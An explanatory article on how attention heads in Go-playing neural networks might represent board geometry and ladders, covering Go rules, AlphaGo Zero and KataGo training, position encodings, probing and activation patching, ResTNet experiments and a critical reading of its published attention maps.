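# How attention heads in Go-playing neural networks represent board geometry and tactical patterns

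## Go, the networks that play it, and the tools for looking inside them

Go is a two-player board game whose strongest players since the late 2010s have been computer programs built around neural networks. Given a board position, such a network outputs a probability for every possible next move and an estimate of who will win. To do this, it computes millions of intermediate numbers. Training determines how they are computed, but none of them is labeled with its meaning. Interpretability research tries to find out what these numbers represent. For example, it might test whether some part of the network records how far a stone is from the edge, or that a threatened group cannot escape.

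Most Go programs of the past decade used convolutional networks, which combine values from neighbouring points. Transformers use attention heads, which can combine values from any two points in a single step. KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, adopted transformers in July 2026. There is still little research on attention heads in Go networks. The best experiments that change a network's internal values were done on Leela Zero, a convolutional Go program, and on chess networks.

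### The rules and the ladder

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, called points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black starts, and a stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Smaller boards, such as 9 by 9, use the same rules.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group. (Players also say "string" or "chain", and the British Go Association's *How to Play* uses "group" for several strings that lie close together.) The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in the corner. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. Players may not fill the last liberty of their own group unless the move captures something.

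That prohibition permanently protects a group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, and the first of those moves would be illegal self-capture. A group that cannot make two eyes and is cut off by safe enemy stones is lost, even while it remains on the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who has surrounded more of the board wins, after an adjustment for captured stones and for Black's first move.

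A ladder is a forced chase along a diagonal. The diagram shows the lower left corner of a board of any size. B is a black stone and W is a white one.

```
6   .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  B  B  .  .
4   .  .  .  W  B  .
3   .  .  .  .  .  .
2   .  .  .  .  .  .
1   .  .  .  .  .  .
    A  B  C  D  E  F
```

White's stone on D4 has two liberties, C4 and D3, and it is Black's turn. The table shows the chase twice, first on the board as drawn and then with one extra white stone on B2.

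| Move | Played at | Liberties of the white group afterwards | The same, with a white stone on B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Black | D3 | C4 | C4 |
| 2 White | C4 | B4, C3 | B4, C3 |
| 3 Black | B4 | C3 | C3 |
| 4 White | C3 | B3, C2 | B3, C2 |
| 5 Black | C2 | B3 | B3 |
| 6 White | B3 | A3, B2 | A2, A3, B1: White escapes |
| 7 Black | A3 | B2 | |
| 8 White | B2 | A2, B1 | |
| 9 Black | B1 | A2 | |
| 10 White | A2 | A1 | |
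| 11 Black | A1 | none: Black captures six stones | |

Each white move gains one liberty and each black move takes one away, until White reaches the edge of the board. Black has to chase from the correct side. At move 3, Black C3 would also leave White with one liberty, but White would then play B4 and have three.

The stone on B2 is a ladder breaker. It changes nothing for five moves, but at move 6 the fleeing group connects to it and has three liberties, which Black cannot reduce to one in a single turn. Black is now in trouble, because a white stone on D2 would leave Black's stones on C2 and D3 with one liberty each. A breaker's exact position matters. In one exercise in *Day Eight*, a lesson from the online Go server Pandanet, moving a white stone by one line makes a working ladder fail.

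On a full-size board, the ladder breaker may be more than a dozen lines from the stone under attack, with dozens of forced moves in between. A beginner can trace the diagonal with a finger. This is harder for a network because the right first move depends on a distant stone and the exact path to it.

### Policy, value and search

AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, set the pattern for later Go programs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its input as 17 grids of 19 by 19 zeros and ones. Eight grids mark the current player's stones, now and at the seven preceding time steps. Eight more do the same for the opponent, and the last gives the colour to move. The input contains no liberties, eyes or ladders, so any such fact inside this network is one that the network computed. (KataGo differs here: its input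 includes information about ladders.)

The policy output has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value output is a single number between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). Both come from one shared body, with a small separate part on top for each output.

In play, the program adds a tree search. Each round of the search starts at the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations. At each step, it takes the average value found so far after each move, adds a bonus, and picks the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits, so it favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages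 along the path. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 rounds per move in training and then favoured the moves with the most visits.

The search picks better moves than the bare policy does, and training exploits that difference. The program plays games against itself with search. It stores, for each position, the search's move probabilities π and the eventual winner z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

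(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²,

where v is the network's value, p its policy and c a small constant. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second pulls the policy towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the next round of games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, built KataGo on the same loop and added further targets, among them a forecast of which player will own each point at the end.

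Search accounts for a large share of a program's strength. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it, when the network played the move to which it gave the highest probability. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Even without search, the network was close to AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the version that beat the European champion in 2015.

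Studies of a network's internal values look at a single pass from board to outputs, with no search. In that pass the network cannot try out a ladder move by move, so whatever it computes about the outcome has to come from the arithmetic of its layers. During play, search may correct a mistake made in the single pass. Win rates usually measure the network and search together, so they are weak evidence about either alone. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero, even with search, mastered ladders much later in training than many other Go concepts, although human players learn them among the first.

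### Convolution and the residual stream

A convolutional network holds its intermediate numbers in channels, each a 19 by 19 grid. AlphaGo Zero has 256 channels at every layer of its main body. A 3x3 convolution computes the new value at a point from the old values at that point and its eight neighbours, across all channels:

new(k, r, s) = Σ w(k, c, a, b) · old(c, r + a, s + b).

Here k is the new channel, r and s are the row and column, and the sum runs over all old channels c and over the offsets a and b, which are each −1, 0 or 1. With 256 channels, every new number is a weighted sum of 9 × 256 = 2,304 old ones. The weights w are the same at every point, so a pattern detector that works in one corner also works elsewhere, except where the edge of the board affects the result.

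Information therefore moves at most one line per convolution, including diagonally. The values at D4 can depend on a stone at B2 after two convolutions, while information needs 18 to cross the board from one corner to the opposite one. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has 39 convolutions in its body, so every point can in principle influence every other, but distant points can do so only if many successive layers pass on the relevant information. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's author, David Wu, calls this a weakness of the original design. One of his first changes was to let a single layer collect information from the whole board, and the network became much stronger.

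The convolutions come in pairs, called residual blocks. In AlphaGo Zero a block applies a convolution, a rescaling step and a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A second convolution and rescaling follow. Then the block adds its original input to the result and applies a last rectifier. If x is the input and F(x) the outcome of the two convolutions, the block returns

rectifier(x + F(x)).

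The block therefore modifies its input without having to rebuild it, so information computed early can remain until the end of the network if no later block removes it.

A transformer also keeps a running sum, made up of the initial input vector and the outputs of all layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a matrix multiplication and writes to it by addition, and the stream itself performs no computation. Because each vector in the stream has many dimensions, different layers can store different information in different directions of the same vector. The term fits convolutional Go networks a little loosely, because in AlphaGo Zero a rectifier clips the running sum after each addition. Researchers can still examine or alter the sum between any two blocks.

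### Attention

A transformer for Go keeps one vector, called a token, for each point on the board. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents ResTNet, a network that mixes residual blocks with transformer blocks. To pass data from a residual block to a transformer block, ResTNet collects all the channel values at each point into that point's token, and it later puts them back in place. The two formats match so closely that this conversion only rearranges the values.

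An attention head then updates every token with information from the others. It multiplies each token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. (This "value" has nothing to do with the estimate of who will win.) The query of the point under update, multiplied with the key of another point, gives a score for that pair. If the score is high, much of the other point's value vector flows into the update. With the queries, keys and values of all points stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

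softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a query or key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which would hamper training. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

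On a full-size board, the softmax divides the weight among 361 points. If all the scores are equal, each point receives about 0.28 percent. For one point to receive half the weight when the other 360 have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by about 5.9. A head can therefore take something close to an average of the whole board or concentrate on one or two points. If the query from D4 matched the key from B2, information about the ladder breaker would reach D4 in one step, whatever the distance.

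A layer usually runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. ResTNet has four heads per transformer block. In its 9x9 version, a token has 256 numbers, so each head's queries and keys have length 64 if the numbers are divided equally among the heads, as is usual. Another matrix maps each head's result back to the token's full length, and the layer adds all the results to the residual stream. Because a layer's heads contribute separate terms to this sum, as Elhage and colleagues point out, an experimenter can remove one head's term without changing the others.

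Elhage and colleagues also separate two functions of a head. Queries and keys determine where the head moves information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. An attention map shows only where the information comes from, so a map in which D4 attends strongly to B2 does not show whether the head moves the colour of the stone on B2, its number of liberties or something that has no name in Go.

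The maps are also large. With 361 tokens, a head has 361 × 361 = 130,321 weights for every board position. A published picture normally shows only the 361 weights in one row, which belong to one chosen point. In ResTNet's 19x19 version, three of the ten blocks are transformer blocks, with twelve heads in total and therefore 1,563,852 weights per position. With so many rows to choose from, it is easy to find a few pictures that resemble Go concepts, but hard to tell how typical they are without counting how often such patterns appear across many positions.

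The attention formula contains no information about the layout of the board. Shuffling the tokens only shuffles the head's outputs in the same way, so a separate component, the position encoding, has to supply the geometry.

### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train to predict some fact about the board from a network's frozen internal values. To test for liberties, they would collect these values at many occupied points, label each point with the liberties of its group, train the probe on part of the data and score it on the rest. A high score means the information is present in a form that a simple model can extract. Researchers need to compare the score with a baseline, such as the same probe trained on the raw board or on an untrained network, because some facts are easy to compute directly from the stones.

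Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. The residual stream may encode the liberty count of every group while the policy depends on something else that correlates with it. Attention maps have the same limit. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments, most of them on language, in which researchers replaced a network's attention weights with very different ones and got the same predictions. In others, removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little. An attention map can look sensible to a human expert and still misrepresent how the network reaches its output. To show that a network uses something, researchers have to change it and check whether the output changes.

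In ablation, the bluntest method, the experimenter removes a component's contribution, such as the output of one head, and measures how much worse the network performs. Setting the output to zero is simple, but the component may never normally produce zero, and the rest of the network may fail just because the value is unfamiliar. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to replace the output with its average over a data set. Another option is to insert the component's output from a different input. With any of these methods, a small effect is hard to interpret because other components may compensate. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution.

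Activation patching is more selective. It uses two inputs that differ in one respect, and *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as three passes through the network. For the ladder above, the two inputs would be the original board and the same board with a white ladder breaker on B2. The experimenter runs the network on each and records the policy's probability for D3, the move that starts the ladder. The third pass uses the board with the breaker again, but the experimenter replaces the network's values at one place, such as the output of one head at D4, with those saved from the board without the breaker. If the probability of D3 changes to its value without the breaker, the saved values were sufficient to produce the difference. If it doesn't change, the difference depends on other components, either instead of this one or together with it.

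The copying can also go from the board with the breaker to the board without it, which tests whether the original values were necessary for the original output. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads each signal that the ladder works, and either signal is enough for the policy to favour D3. Spoiling one head then has no effect, but restoring one head on the other board has a large effect. If the policy needs both signals, the pattern reverses. Both directions test only the differences between the two boards, so they do not detect components that respond to features common to both, such as the black stones around D4. A result from one pair of boards also may not hold for other ladders.

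An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching restricts the change to a single connection, so that one later component receives the altered values and all the others receive the originals. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as patching the edges of the network's computation instead of its nodes. Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching confuses. An early head might influence the policy only through a later head, or it might do so directly while the later head takes its output as input and strengthens or weakens the effect. Patching the whole early head changes the policy in both cases, but patching only its direct path to the policy changes it only in the second.

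## How attention heads can represent lines and distance

### How far information travels

A signal needs nine residual blocks, each with two convolutions, to cross a full-size board from corner to corner, whereas an attention head carries it that far in one step.

Nine blocks is the minimum for a signal to travel from corner to corner. With 18 convolutions, the signal has to move diagonally at every layer, so it has only one route, whereas the signal from a stone two lines away can reach the same point by an enormous number of routes. Training therefore has to find weights that preserve the distant signal at every step while also processing whatever else is on the board along the way.

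KataGo's developers have seen this limit in practice in a specially trained network with only six residual blocks, whose twelve block convolutions cover 12 lines. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, this network may match or beat many of KataGo's older 10-block networks in normal games at equal amounts of search, but it has too few layers to perceive the whole board at once. It may therefore be unusually weak when very large groups are in danger or race to capture each other.

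Larger convolutional networks in the KataGo family partly remedy this with global pooling, which Wu introduced. A pooling layer computes the average and maximum of each channel in a chosen set over the whole board. It uses a small matrix to turn these values into one number for each of the other channels, then adds that number to the channel at every point.

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu gives two examples where it helps a good deal just to know that something exists somewhere, or how much of it there is. One is ko, a shape in which the players could recapture a single stone from each other forever if the rules didn't forbid immediate recapture. A player first has to make a threat elsewhere that the opponent must answer, so a ko in one corner can depend on whether such threats exist in another. The other example is the score, because a player who is behind should take more risks.

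Reading a ladder depends on where the stones are, which global pooling alone does not preserve. If a channel marks white stones with a one and everything else with a zero, moving a white stone from B2 to B1 changes neither the channel's average nor its maximum, but it may decide whether the ladder works. Earlier convolutions could mark the relevant stone in a special channel before the pooling, but they would then have already done much of the geometric computation. The pooled number is also the same at every point, whereas an attention head can give D4 and Q16 entirely different information.

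This flexibility requires each head to compute a score for every pair of points, which means about twenty times as many scores on a 19x19 board as on a 9x9 board. A convolution's computation grows only with the number of points, by a factor of about 4.5.

### A head that looks along a diagonal

Reach is useful only if the head can tell one distant point from another. The simplest way to supply the geometry is an absolute position encoding, in which the network learns a vector for each of the 361 points and adds it to that point's token at the start. Queries and keys then contain information about location, so a head can learn that D4 should attend to C3 and B2, but it has to learn this separately for each starting point. The encoding has no built-in similarity between the step from D4 to C3 and the step from Q16 to P15, although both go one line down and one to the left. An absolute encoding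 does make the edges and corners easy to recognise, and these matter a great deal in Go.

A relative encoding depends on the offset between two points instead. In its simplest form, each head has a table of learned scalar biases, one for every possible offset. On a full-size board, the row and column differences each run from −18 to 18, so the table has 37 × 37 = 1,369 entries. The head adds the matching bias to each pair's score before the softmax. A pattern learned at one point then applies at all the others, as in a convolution.

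The following numbers are a constructed illustration, not measurements from a network. White has a stone on G7 that Black wants to chase towards the lower left corner. Six points lie ahead of it on the diagonal: F6, E5, D4, C3, B2 and A1. Suppose that a head has a bias of 4 for these six offsets and 0 for all others, and that the contents of the points make no difference at first. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the share of attention that goes to the diagonal when the head updates G7 is

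6 × 54.6 / (6 × 54.6 + 355) ≈ 0.48.

Each of the six points gets 8 percent of the weight, and each of the other 355 gets about 0.15 percent. Now let the queries and keys match in such a way that a white stone adds 3 to the score of its point. If there is such a stone on C3, its score rises to 7, and C3 alone gets

e⁷ / (e⁷ + 5 × e⁴ + 355) ≈ 0.64.

The same stone away from the diagonal would get less than 3 percent of the attention. The head combines two conditions, "on this line" and "a white stone", by adding their scores. Because the softmax is exponential, adding scores multiplies weights, so a point that meets both conditions gets far more weight than a point that meets only one.

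C3 would receive a smaller share of the attention on a real middle-game board. With 100 other white stones off the line, each also adding 3 to its score, C3's share falls to 30 percent and those stones together receive 55 percent. A bias of 8 instead of 4 would restore C3's share to about 78 percent. A head therefore needs a strong positional preference to find one stone on a crowded board, and its attention map would show a line on almost every board, whether or not there was a ladder.

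| Constructed case | Weight on C3 | Weight on the other five diagonal points | Weight on the rest of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias 4, no stones | 8% | 40% | 52% |
| Bias 4, white stone on C3 | 64% | 16% | 21% |
| Bias 4, white stone on C3 and 100 elsewhere | 30% | 8% | 62% |
| Bias 8, white stone on C3 and 100 elsewhere | 78% | 19% | 3% |

The same table can also encode distance. If E5 and C3 both hold white stones, a flat bias gives them equal weight, and the head outputs their average. In a ladder, the first stone in its path usually matters more. Suppose the bias falls by 1 with each line of distance. E5 is two lines from G7 and C3 is four, so E5 receives e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of C3. A steeper slope would make the head attend almost only to the nearest stone.

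Such a head can deliver relevant information to the point where the network uses it, but it would not solve a ladder alone. In the ladder from the lower left corner, the fleeing stones occupied two neighbouring diagonals, with D4, C3 and B2 on one and C4, B3 and A2 on the other. A breaker can also lie beside the path. The head would therefore need to cover a band of points, and later layers would have to work out how a stone at a particular place in that band affects the chase.

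### Encodings that depend on the stones

A scalar bias is the same on every board, so the head in the illustration attends to the lower left from every point, even if the point is empty or has a stone that would run in another direction. The network could use a separate head for each of the four diagonal directions, but a more flexible encoding makes that unnecessary.

Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani proposed one in 2018, and Ju and colleagues cite it as the relative encoding of ResTNet. It replaces the single number for each offset with learned vectors. For a query q at point i and a key k at point j, the score becomes

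qᵢ · (kⱼ + aⱼ₋ᵢ) / √d,

where aⱼ₋ᵢ is the vector for the offset from i to j, and d is again the length of a query. Multiplying out gives the ordinary score plus an extra term, qᵢ · aⱼ₋ᵢ / √d. That term does the job of the scalar bias, but its size depends on the query, and so on what the network has already computed at point i.

Suppose that one number in the query is large when a stone would flee to the lower left, and another is large when it would flee to the lower right. The vectors for offsets on the first diagonal have a large entry in the first place, and those for the second diagonal have one in the second place. The same head then looks down a different diagonal depending on the situation, and where both numbers are zero it has no preference for either. (Some chess networks go further and compute positional biases from the whole board.)

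Shaw and colleagues also add offset vectors to the values. If w is the attention weight and v the value vector, the head returns

Σ wᵢⱼ (vⱼ + bⱼ₋ᵢ),

with b a second set of learned vectors. The result can thus include the direction and distance of the source along with its contents. With a scalar bias, G7 might receive the information "a white stone" without any indication of whether it came from E5 or from B2, unless the tokens themselves contain their coordinates. For a ladder, that is a serious loss.

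Shaw and colleagues designed their method for sentences, in which an offset is a single number. ResTNet turns the board into a sequence of tokens by listing its points row by row or column by column. If an encoding used only positions in that sequence, an offset of +1 in a row-by-row list would usually mean the neighbour on the right, but at the right edge it would mean the first point of the next row, on the far side of the board. A table of row and column differences avoids this problem. Ju and colleagues do not describe how they adapted the method to two dimensions. They also cite Shaw's paper for the encoding in CoAtNet, an image-recognition network that uses a scalar bias instead. A researcher would therefore have to check the code before attributing a query-dependent diagonal to a ResTNet head.

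Rotary encoding, which many language models use, divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. If both tokens move by the same amount, both arrows turn equally and the dot product stays the same, so the attention score depends on the tokens' relative position.

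If arrows rotate by 20 degrees per line along a single row of the board, two arrows of length 1 that start in the same direction give a score of 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 3 and −1 at distance 9. If the arrows start 60 degrees apart, the score peaks three lines away on one side. At distance 18 the arrows have made a full turn and the score repeats, so the encoding uses many pairs with different rotation speeds.

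A board has two dimensions, and a common solution is to rotate half of the pairs according to the row and the other half according to the column. This creates an obstacle for diagonals. If every point has the same key before rotation, the score is a sum f(Δr) + g(Δc), where Δr and Δc are the differences in row and column. Then

score(1,1) + score(2,2) = score(1,2) + score(2,1),

because both sides contain f(1), f(2), g(1) and g(2) once each. The head cannot favour both points on the diagonal over both of the points beside it. It can easily favour a whole row or column, or a single offset such as two down and two left, but not a diagonal line as such.

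One way around this is to turn an arrow in proportion to the row number minus the column number. The arrow then has the same angle all along a line in one of the two diagonal directions, so a head can pick out that line. Including coordinates in the tokens also helps, because the keys are then no longer equal. The choice of encoding therefore affects which lines a head can follow from position alone and which require help from earlier layers.

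### ResTNet's mixture of convolution and attention

Ju and colleagues tested how much attention helps a Go network and where in the network it helps. They write R for a residual block and T for a transformer block, so RRTRRT has two residual blocks and a transformer block, then the same three again. After the attention step, a transformer block processes each token separately with a small two-layer network. In ResTNet, the middle layer of this small network is twice as long as the token.

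Eleven networks of six blocks each were trained on 9x9 Go through self-play. Each training run produced one million games and took about 200 hours on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. Every network then played 2,000 games at two seconds per move, 500 against each of four KataGo networks with 6 to 15 blocks. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about plus or minus two percentage points.

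| Network | Time per evaluation (ms) | Parameters (millions) | Win rate against KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 residual blocks | 3.07 | 7.15 | 54.60% |
| 5 residual, then 1 transformer | 3.65 | 6.62 | 56.00% |
| 4 residual, then 2 transformer | 4.24 | 5.97 | 51.75% |
| 3 residual, then 3 transformer | 5.00 | 5.31 | 47.85% |
| 2 residual, then 4 transformer | 5.88 | 4.66 | 37.40% |
| 1 residual, then 5 transformer | 6.33 | 4.00 | 31.15% |
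| 6 transformer blocks | 8.13 | 3.36 | 39.85% |
| TRRRRT | 4.57 | 5.97 | 43.90% |
| RTRRRT | 4.57 | 5.97 | 54.35% |
| RRTRRT | 4.57 | 5.97 | 60.80% |
| RRRTRT | 4.57 | 5.97 | 49.10% |

The pure transformer did much worse than the pure convolutional network, but it had fewer than half as many parameters and took more than two and a half times as long per evaluation. In two seconds, a program that evaluates one position at a time can evaluate about 650 positions with the convolutional network and about 250 with the transformer, so some of the gap must come from the smaller search. The result is useful for choosing a network to win games on that hardware, but it does not measure how well attention can model Go.

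The last four rows make a cleaner comparison because these networks have the same blocks, number of parameters and speed, and differ only in the position of the first transformer block. Their win rates range from 43.90 to 60.80 percent. Ju and colleagues conclude from the poor result of TRRRRT that a network should extract local patterns before global ones. This makes sense because a token in the first block contains little information about its surroundings, so a head can hardly identify stones in danger or the end of a ladder. After two residual blocks, the token can summarise a small area of the board.

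Convolution also has an advantage at close range. It has separate weights for each of the nine points in its window, so it can treat the left neighbour differently from the right one. An attention head mixes the points it attends to into one weighted average. To keep eight neighbours fully separate in a single layer, a network would need about eight heads, each attending to one neighbour, and a ResTNet block has four. Go depends heavily on such details, since one stone more or less next to an empty point can decide whether that point is an eye.

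In the same four rows, however, moving the first transformer block from third place to fourth lowers the win rate by almost 12 points, which the principle of local patterns first does not explain. Ju and colleagues suggest that repeating RRT balances the two kinds of information well. But their confidence intervals cover only chance variation in the games, not differences between training runs of the same design. With one published result per design, chance differences in training could account for part of the spread, and RRTRRT's result also benefited from being selected as the best of eleven.

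Reach alone cannot explain its advantage over six residual blocks. Points on a 9x9 board are at most eight lines apart, and six residual blocks contain twelve convolutions, so the convolutional network could already connect any two points. If attention caused the gain, it did so by making these connections easier to learn or by leaving more layers free to use the result.

On the 19x19 board, Ju and colleagues compared ten residual blocks with the mixed design RRRTRRTRRT, again in 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, but this time at five seconds per move. The convolutional network won 53.6 percent of its games and the mixed one 60.9 percent, a difference that is well outside the confidence intervals and corresponds to roughly 50 Elo points. Information could in principle cross the whole board in the convolutional network here too, but only barely, since its blocks had 20 convolutions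 to cover a distance of 18 lines.

Both 19x19 networks were trained on one million games by strong amateurs on the Tygem server, because self-play at this size would have taken too much compute. They therefore learned to predict human moves rather than moves chosen by search. Their opponents were four ten-block KataGo networks rated between about 10,100 and 10,700 on KataGo's own scale, far below its best networks. The 15-block opponent from the 9x9 test is rated about 12,000. The 60.9 percent win rate against KataGo was thus measured against small networks from early in its training run.

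ResTNet remains useful for interpretability because its published attention maps come from this 19x19 network. Convolutions process the tokens before they reach its attention heads, so a head that attends to a stone may be responding to information that a residual block computed from the stone's surroundings.

### KataGo's change to transformers

Other early attempts also gave transformers a limited role in Go. Sagri and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers for Computer Go* (2023), replaced the residual network with EfficientFormer, a transformer built for speed, and trained it on KataGo's self-play games. According to Ju and colleagues, it achieved a higher win rate on machines without a graphics processor. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network first made for images. Its developers rated it just below superhuman strength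 when it used 32,768 search visits per move, about twenty times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training. Transformers could play Go very well by then, but nobody had a strong reason to prefer them to other networks.

That changed in May 2026, when KataGo added experimental support for training transformers, though the engine that plays the games could not yet run them (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026). The same release added Muon, a training method that, according to the release notes, works much faster than the project's earlier ones.

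Version 1.17.0, the first official release that could play with transformers, followed on July 29. KataGo's *About This Run*, the home page of the project's public training effort, calls the new networks "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". Version 1.18 then made transformers faster and corrected some rules for generating data. On August 25, the developers uploaded the first transformers to the main run and prepared to switch self-play to them, so that the networks would learn from games transformers had played. By September 15, the project had stopped accepting contributions from older versions.

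KataGo's strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer, kata1-tf3-b11c768. The b11 and c768 in its name stand for 11 blocks and 768 channels. One of the strong convolutional networks that preceded it in April had 40 blocks and the same number of channels, though the two kinds of block contain different things.

Its place at the top of the rating list does not mean that a transformer would win at equal time. KataGo computes these ratings from games in which both sides search the same number of positions, however long that takes. This favours large, slow networks, and the project estimates that each doubling of speed is worth 150 to 250 Elo. Ju and colleagues, by contrast, tested ResTNet at equal time.

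Some evidence from outside the project supports the efficiency claim. AI Sensei, an online service that analyses players' games, moved its servers to the strongest KataGo transformer about a week after the release. It kept the number of search steps the same and reported that the analysis was significantly stronger, ran at about the same speed, and misread complicated fights less often. The service sells this analysis and gave no win rates, so its report is better evidence about speed than about strength.

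The transformers also may not have reached their full strength. In September, KataGo's developers said they were experimenting with solutions to training problems that were probably holding the transformers back.

The pure transformer's poor results on 9x9 boards therefore do not show that attention works poorly for Go in general. That network had 3.4 million parameters and learned from one million games. The KataGo run has collected more than 106 million training games since 2020, and its new networks are far larger. More data plausibly favours attention, because a convolution assumes from the start that neighbouring points are related, while attention has to learn most of this from examples. Better training methods and faster code may also have contributed. No published experiment varies these factors one at a time for Go.

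Two design details matter more than the rating for the study of attention heads: whether any convolutions remain in front of the heads, as they do in ResTNet, and how the network encodes position, which the training page does not specify. If KataGo's transformers rotate queries and keys separately for rows and columns, a head that follows a diagonal must get part of its geometry from the contents of the tokens. An experimenter who removed only the position encoding would miss that part. If the transformers use a full table of offsets instead, the diagonal could be visible in the learned parameters without running the network on any board. KataGo's training code is public, so researchers can check both details before drawing attention maps.

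## What the attention maps of a Go network show

### How a map is made

To draw an attention map, a researcher runs the network on one board position, picks a layer, a head and a query point (the point whose token the head is updating), and colours each point of the board by its attention weight. *Transformer Progress* (2024), from the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, explains that the signal in such a map travels from the coloured squares to the highlighted one. A bright red stone on a Go map is therefore one whose token has a large weight in the update of the query point. The colour doesn't necessarily mean that the stone is in danger or that the next move will be near it.

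Ju and colleagues published three maps from their 19x19 ResTNet, with the query point in green and higher weights in redder colours. The positions come from two games, one with a ladder and the other with a circular pattern, in which one player's stones form a ring around the opponent's. Black is to move in all three positions.

| Label on the map | Source | Where the attention falls | The authors' reading |
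|---|---|---|---|
| Alive stones | Head 4 of the first transformer block | Only on white stones that survive to the end of the game, all over the board | The head captures life and death |
| Uncertain territory | Head 4 of the second transformer block | On the open centre, with little on three areas that one player has surrounded | The head highlights territory that is still unsettled |
| Critical positions | Head 3 of the second transformer block | On three black stones under attack and a fourth black stone on the middle left | The head captures the ladder |

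These heads sit in the fourth and seventh of ResTNet's ten blocks. Ju and colleagues show no Go map from the last transformer block.

The paper also includes two maps for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In one map, attention falls on the black stones needed for a winning connection and not on the irrelevant ones. The paper interprets the other as showing virtual connections, sets of points that let a player link two groups even if the opponent moves first. These maps come from a separately trained network, so its third head does not correspond to the third head of the Go network.

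### Other explanations for the three Go maps

The head that maps living stones may just collect white stones that earlier layers have marked as safe, rather than work out itself which stones survive. Six convolutions come before it, so each token can already summarise everything within six lines in any direction, an area that often contains all the eyes and liberties of a group. Ju and colleagues argue that these stones would be extremely hard for a convolutional network to recognise because they are spread across the board. But convolutions can often determine a single stone's safety from its surroundings, wherever the other stones are.

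A simpler rule, such as attending to stones with many liberties, might produce nearly the same map, because white stones that survive tend to have more liberties than white stones that die. To tell the two rules apart, a researcher would need a board with a large white group that has many liberties but is doomed, and a small white group that has few liberties but two eyes. A head that tracks survival would attend to the small group and ignore the large one. The map also doesn't show whether the head attends to these stones because they are white or because they are the opponent's. Swapping the colours and giving White the move would answer that.

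Ju and colleagues show the attention map for only one query point, so we can't tell whether the head attends to the same living stones from everywhere on the board. If it does, it gives every point the same summary, much as global pooling does, but if it attends to different stones depending on the query point, it is doing something more specific, such as finding the living stones that could affect that point.

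An even simpler rival explanation for the map of uncertain territory is that the head always gives more weight to central points. Players usually settle the corners and sides before the centre, so such a head would highlight unsettled territory in many middle-game positions. So would a head that gave more weight to empty points far from any stone. A position with a settled centre and an open side would separate these explanations. Ju and colleagues also trained an extra output to forecast the owner of each point, from −1 for White to 1 for Black, which provides a more direct measure of uncertainty. Forecasts near 0 mark unsettled points. A researcher could check over thousands of positions whether the head's weights rise as the forecast approaches 0, and whether this still holds among points at the same distance from the centre.

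In the ladder map, the green query point is the move that starts the escape. The three black stones can then run until they connect to the stone on the middle left. The attention on this distant stone is the most interesting detail in the maps because the escape depends on it. But a head that attended to friendly stones along every possible escape path would also attend to this one, even if the escape failed. A researcher could test this by moving the distant stone just far enough for Black to be captured. If the head still attends to the stone, it is identifying candidate ladder breakers, and another part of the network has to determine whether they work. Ju and colleagues' ladder probe indicates that the network contains information about the outcome, but the probe does not link that information to this head.

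All three readings also depend on how Ju and colleagues chose the maps, which they do not describe. A single board yields 4,332 maps, so if one in a thousand resembled a Go concept by chance, each board would supply about four such maps. They also do not count how often any of the three heads behaves as it does in the published picture.

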